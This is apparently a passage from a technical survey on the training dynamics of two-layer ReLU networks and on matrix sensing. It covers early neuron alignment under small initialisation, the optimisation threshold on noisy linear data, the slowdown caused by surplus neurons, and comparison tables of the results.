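For orthogonal inputs, Town and colleagues showed that neurons with very small starting weights turn first and grow later. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, analyse this early alignment for general data. Both layers train on the averaged loss, with c = 1. Every weight starts at a size of order λ/√m, and each output weight is at least as large as the length of its hidden vector. While the network's output is still close to zero, the errors are close to −y, and neuron r obeys

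dw_r/dt = a_r D_r and da_r/dt = w_r·D_r,

where D_r is 1/n times the sum of y_i x_i over the examples at which the neuron is on. The ratio q_r = w_r/a_r then follows

dq_r/dt = D_r − (q_r·D_r) q_r.

The scale λ no longer appears, so the time a neuron takes to turn towards ±D_r does not depend on λ, whereas the time it takes to grow increases as log(1/λ). If λ is small enough, the neurons finish turning before the loss has fallen noticeably.

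The vector D_r changes whenever the neuron switches on or off at an example, so a neuron stops turning only in a direction w whose D is parallel to w. The number of such directions determines what the network can still learn. Orthogonal inputs have about 2ⁿ of them, so alignment is harmless there. With many examples in few dimensions, there may be only one or two, and a network of any width then behaves like one with one or two neurons. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the λ below which this happens depends on the data but not on m, so the result also holds for infinitely wide networks.

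### Three points that no width can fit

Their counterexample has only three training examples, the one-dimensional inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Each input also has a constant coordinate 1 appended, which gives every neuron an offset. The two-neuron network σ(x + 0.1) + σ(−x/0.9) fits these labels exactly.

A neuron with a positive output weight that is initially on only at −0.9 turns towards (−0.9, 1), which switches it on at 0. Its direction D is then proportional to (−0.9, 1.1), whose inner product with the third input, (0.9, 1), is positive, so the neuron soon switches on there too. Every neuron with a positive output weight that is on at any of the three points ends up on at all of them. The network is then linear on the data, and gradient flow takes it to the least-squares line, which predicts 0.7 everywhere and leaves the loss at 27% of its starting value.

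A positive neuron that was on only at −0.9 could lower the loss further, but none remains. Neurons with negative output weights cannot help, because adding one raises the loss whatever its direction. Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens at every width, for a whole region of similar data sets, once λ is below a fixed threshold.

The result is consistent with earlier proofs that infinitely wide networks reach zero loss. Those proofs need neurons that keep covering all directions. A smooth activation or an infinite data set guarantees this, but a ReLU network trained on three points has neither.

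The condition on the weights helped Dana and colleagues by fixing the signs of the output weights, but it hurts in this example. Without it, some output weights change sign early on, the neurons keep covering all directions, and gradient flow fits the three points. In another experiment without the condition, the network still became equivalent to five neurons on data that needed eight.

Extra width does not always remove bad local minima either. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof that, if all output weights are positive, the loss for a target made of three ReLU neurons in two dimensions has a bad local minimum at every width from three upwards. In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier and Bowditch (2025) show that with a penalty on the squared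 weights, bad minima become a negligible fraction of all local minima once the width m exceeds roughly the smaller of nᵈ and 2ⁿ. For orthogonal data, such a width can be necessary. Training from small weights can still end in one of the remaining bad minima.

### The optimisation threshold

In the three-point example, the labels were chosen to cause trouble. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove a similar failure for ordinary noisy data, with labels y_i = β*·x_i + noise. If n is at least of order d³ log d and λ is at most of order 1/d, gradient flow converges at every width to

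f(x) = σ(β₊·x) − σ(−β₋·x).

The vector β₊ is the least-squares fit to the examples with β*·x ≥ 0, and β₋ is the fit to the rest. The two are nearly equal, so the trained network is nearly linear. Its outputs on the data are determined by only 2d numbers, so it cannot match n noisy labels, even if m is far larger than n. The theorem holds except with probability of order d²/n + 2^(−m).

The threshold comes from the vectors D_r. The theorem assumes that x and −x are equally likely, so any half-space contributes exactly half of the average of y·x. With unlimited data, D_r would therefore equal ½Σβ* for every neuron, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ and is close to the identity. With n examples, D_r deviates from this vector by at most about √(d² log n/n), for all directions at once. The theorem also assumes that no input lies close to the hyperplane β*·x = 0, which leaves a margin of order 1/√d.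 The deviation is smaller than this margin once n is of order d³ log d.

From then until the end of training, the positive neurons are active on exactly the examples with β*·x ≥ 0, and the negative neurons are active on the rest. The Gram matrix H therefore has rank at most 2d, so at least n − 2d of its eigenvalues are zero. Most of the noise lies along the corresponding eigenvectors, where the error never shrinks.

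At the start, H is about λ² times H∞, so in a wide network its smallest eigenvalue is positive, though small. The lazy proofs rely on few neurons switching to preserve that eigenvalue, and this premise fails here. However wide the network is, a neuron with tiny weights crosses most of the hyperplanes where it would switch while hardly moving in absolute terms.

The empty band around the hyperplane is an artificial assumption, and so is the requirement that output weights be at least twice as large as the hidden vectors. Boursier and Flammarion dropped both assumptions in their experiments, training 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs in five dimensions with noise of variance 0.09.

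- Up to about 3,000 examples the network fitted the labels exactly and predicted poorly. Beyond that it stopped fitting them and came close to the least-squares solution, although it still had about 17 hidden weights per example.
- With 500 examples, 69% of the neurons had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (in absolute value) with the least-squares vector. With 5,000 examples, 91% were above 0.9.
- In ten dimensions, interpolation ended at about 10,000 examples, and the network came close to least squares only at around 80,000.

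When the dimension d rises from five to ten, d³ grows by a factor of 8. The point where interpolation ends grows by a factor of three or four, and the point where the network agrees with least squares grows by a factor of about 27. Boursier and Flammarion interpret this as roughly cubic growth, but two values of d are too few to establish an exponent.

Another possible explanation is that the step size is too large for gradient descent to settle at an interpolating solution. But when a run with 8,000 examples was continued with the step size lowered from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁸, the training loss stayed near 0.082, so the step size was not the obstacle in that run. Networks with GeLU, a smooth activation, did worse and failed to interpolate even 500 examples. Theory predicts that infinitely wide networks with smooth activations interpolate, so 10,000 neurons are apparently far from that limit.

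Failing to fit the noise improves prediction. The least-squares solution's error on new data exceeds the noise level by only about d/n, whereas the interpolating networks predicted much worse. If the labels have no noise, alignment does not harm the fit either. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) train both layers on exactly linear labels with one example per step. Every neuron turns towards β* or −β*, and the network reaches any chosen accuracy on new inputs if the initialisation is small enough for that accuracy. With four or more neurons, there are infinitely many perfect solutions with other directions, but training from a small initialisation does not approach them.

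A full theory exists only for simple cases like these. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an overview, describes the dynamics after the early phase as generally hard to predict, and the extension to more than two layers as wide open.

### How a surplus neuron slows training

Extra neurons can slow training even when the loss still reaches zero. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, study a target that is a single ReLU neuron, σ(v·x). The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is averaged over the whole distribution, as if n were infinite. The network is a sum of m ReLU neurons with output weights fixed at 1 and very small initial weights. The loss falls exponentially when m = 1 but only as t⁻³ for any larger m, where Xu and Du prove upper and lower bounds of this order.

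Two neurons are enough to see why. Let v = (1, 0), and suppose that training has reached w_1 = (½, s) and w_2 = (½, −s) for a small s. The two vectors add up to v, so the output is exact wherever both neurons are on or both are off. It is wrong only in the thin wedges of inputs where one is on and the other off. The share of inputs in the wedges is proportional to s, and so is the error there, which makes the average squared error proportional to s³. Working out the constants for small s gives

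L ≈ 4s³/(3π) and ds/dt ≈ −2s²/π,

so s ≈ π/(2t) and L ≈ 1.6/t³.

A single neuron with a sideways error z is wrong on half of all inputs. Its loss is about z²/4, the gradient is proportional to z, and the loss falls as exp(−t). Reducing the loss from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² takes about 14 units of time with one neuron and about 11,700 with two.

In the two-neuron case, the loss falls at relative speed μ(t) = 3/t. This speed shrinks to zero, so the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition fails near the solution.

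For general m, Xu and Du track the differences between the neurons' sideways components and show that these shrink no faster than 1/t. This fails for some starts, such as those where all the sideways components are parallel, but a random start avoids them with probability one. The upper bound uses the inequality ‖∇L‖ ≥ constant × L^(2/3). Zhou, Ge and Jin had proved a weaker version with L in place of L^(2/3). Their version gives a loss of order 1/t and does not bound how far the neurons drift. With the stronger inequality, the gradient shrinks as 1/t² and the total drift is finite, so no neuron reaches zero, where the loss is not smooth.

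The theorem requires starting weights below order m^(−4226), about 10⁻¹²⁷² for m = 2 neurons. Xu and Du did not try to optimise this exponent, and their experiments show the t⁻³ decay with ordinary starting weights of standard deviation 0.1.

With a finite training set, the slow phase should end once no training inputs are left in the wedges, since the problem is then ordinary regression. In the two-neuron example this happens at around t = 2n. With a thousand examples, the loss is then about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the slowdown matters mainly for very accurate fits.

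In *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025) extend the upper bound of order t⁻³ to targets with several orthogonal neurons of equal length. They assume that each trained neuron starts clearly closer to one target neuron than to the others. They do not prove a matching lower bound, so it remains open whether such networks must train this slowly.

### Tied factors in matrix sensing

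Matrix sensing shows the same effect in a simpler setting. The task is to recover a p × p matrix M of low rank r from linear measurements of its entries. When M is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, the usual method writes the estimate as XXᵀ, where X has k columns, and runs gradient descent on X. The squared error falls exponentially if k = r. Xiong, Ding and Du (2023) prove in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* that, for a fully observed matrix, the error after t steps falls no faster than 1/t² when k is sufficiently far above r and the random start is small.

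The surplus columns have to shrink to zero. The simplest case is a single number x whose square should equal 0. The loss is x⁴/2, so dx/dt = −2x³. The gradient weakens as x shrinks, so x² decreases only as 1/(4t).

Now write the same number as a product fg of two separate factors. Gradient flow gives

df/dt = −fg² and dg/dt = −gf²,

so f² − g² stays constant, as in the linear networks of Zhang and Peyré. If f starts larger than g, then g shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(f² − g²)t). Only one factor has to vanish, and the other keeps the gradient strong.

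Xiong and colleagues prove this for whole matrices, where the estimate is FGᵀ and F starts three times as large as G. The squared error then falls exponentially even with surplus columns, but at a rate proportional to α², where α is the starting scale. With α = 0.1, f² − g² is about 0.009 in the single-number example, so g takes about 78 units of time to halve. Xiong and colleagues remove this dependence on α with a single extra step late in training, which increases the imbalance between F and G without changing their product. *On the Benefits of Weight Normalization for Overparameterized Matrix Sensing* (2025) reaches a faster rate by training the lengths and directions of the weights separately, and adding more surplus columns then speeds up convergence.

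The symmetry that causes this slowdown is different from symmetric initialisation. The two factors in XXᵀ are tied, so they stay equal throughout training, whereas the two neurons in a cancelling pair have separate weights, which training moves apart. The closest counterpart of tied factors in a network is a layer-balanced neuron, for which a_r² − ‖w_r‖², the analogue of f² − g², is zero.

### Starting scale, data, width and cancelling pairs

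| Result | Data | Start | Width | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boursier and Flammarion, three points | three points in the plane | small λ, large enough output weights | any | stops at the least-squares fit |
| Boursier and Flammarion, linear labels | noisy, n at least of order d³ log d | λ at most of order 1/d | any | stops near the least-squares fit |
| Xu and Du | one target neuron, infinitely many inputs | very small, output weights 1 | two or more | loss of order t⁻³ |
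| Xiong and colleagues, tied factors | matrix of rank r | small | k well above r | squared error at least of order t⁻² |

All four results assume small initial weights, and the failures in the first two depend on this assumption. Large initial weights lead to the lazy regime, where theory predicts a perfect fit. Boursier and Flammarion note that confirming this experimentally on their linear problem with large n would take an extremely large network.

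None of these papers proves that symmetric initialisation removes the failure or slowdown it describes. For early alignment, it probably does not. The output already starts close to zero, so making it exactly zero changes little. The alignment argument also appears to apply to cancelling pairs, because it treats each neuron separately and requires both output signs to occur, which the pairs guarantee.

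Pairs help if the output weights are frozen and the output scale c is large enough, because then no neuron switches and a wide enough network fits the three points exactly. On noisy linear labels, the same method would also fit the noise.

The theorem for the single-neuron target fixes every output weight at 1, so it does not cover pairs. A network with two or more pairs still has several neurons of the same sign, so the same thin wedges can open between them. Whether pairs restore exponential convergence is an open question.

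In the single-number version of matrix sensing, pairs do help. Replacing x² by x² − y², with x and y both starting at α, makes the output start at zero, and gradient flow keeps xy constant. If a disturbance moves the output away from zero without changing xy, the output returns at a rate of at least 8α², because x² − y² is the product of two unequal factors, x + y and x − y. The gain again depends on the starting scale, and the calculation covers one number rather than a matrix or a ReLU network.
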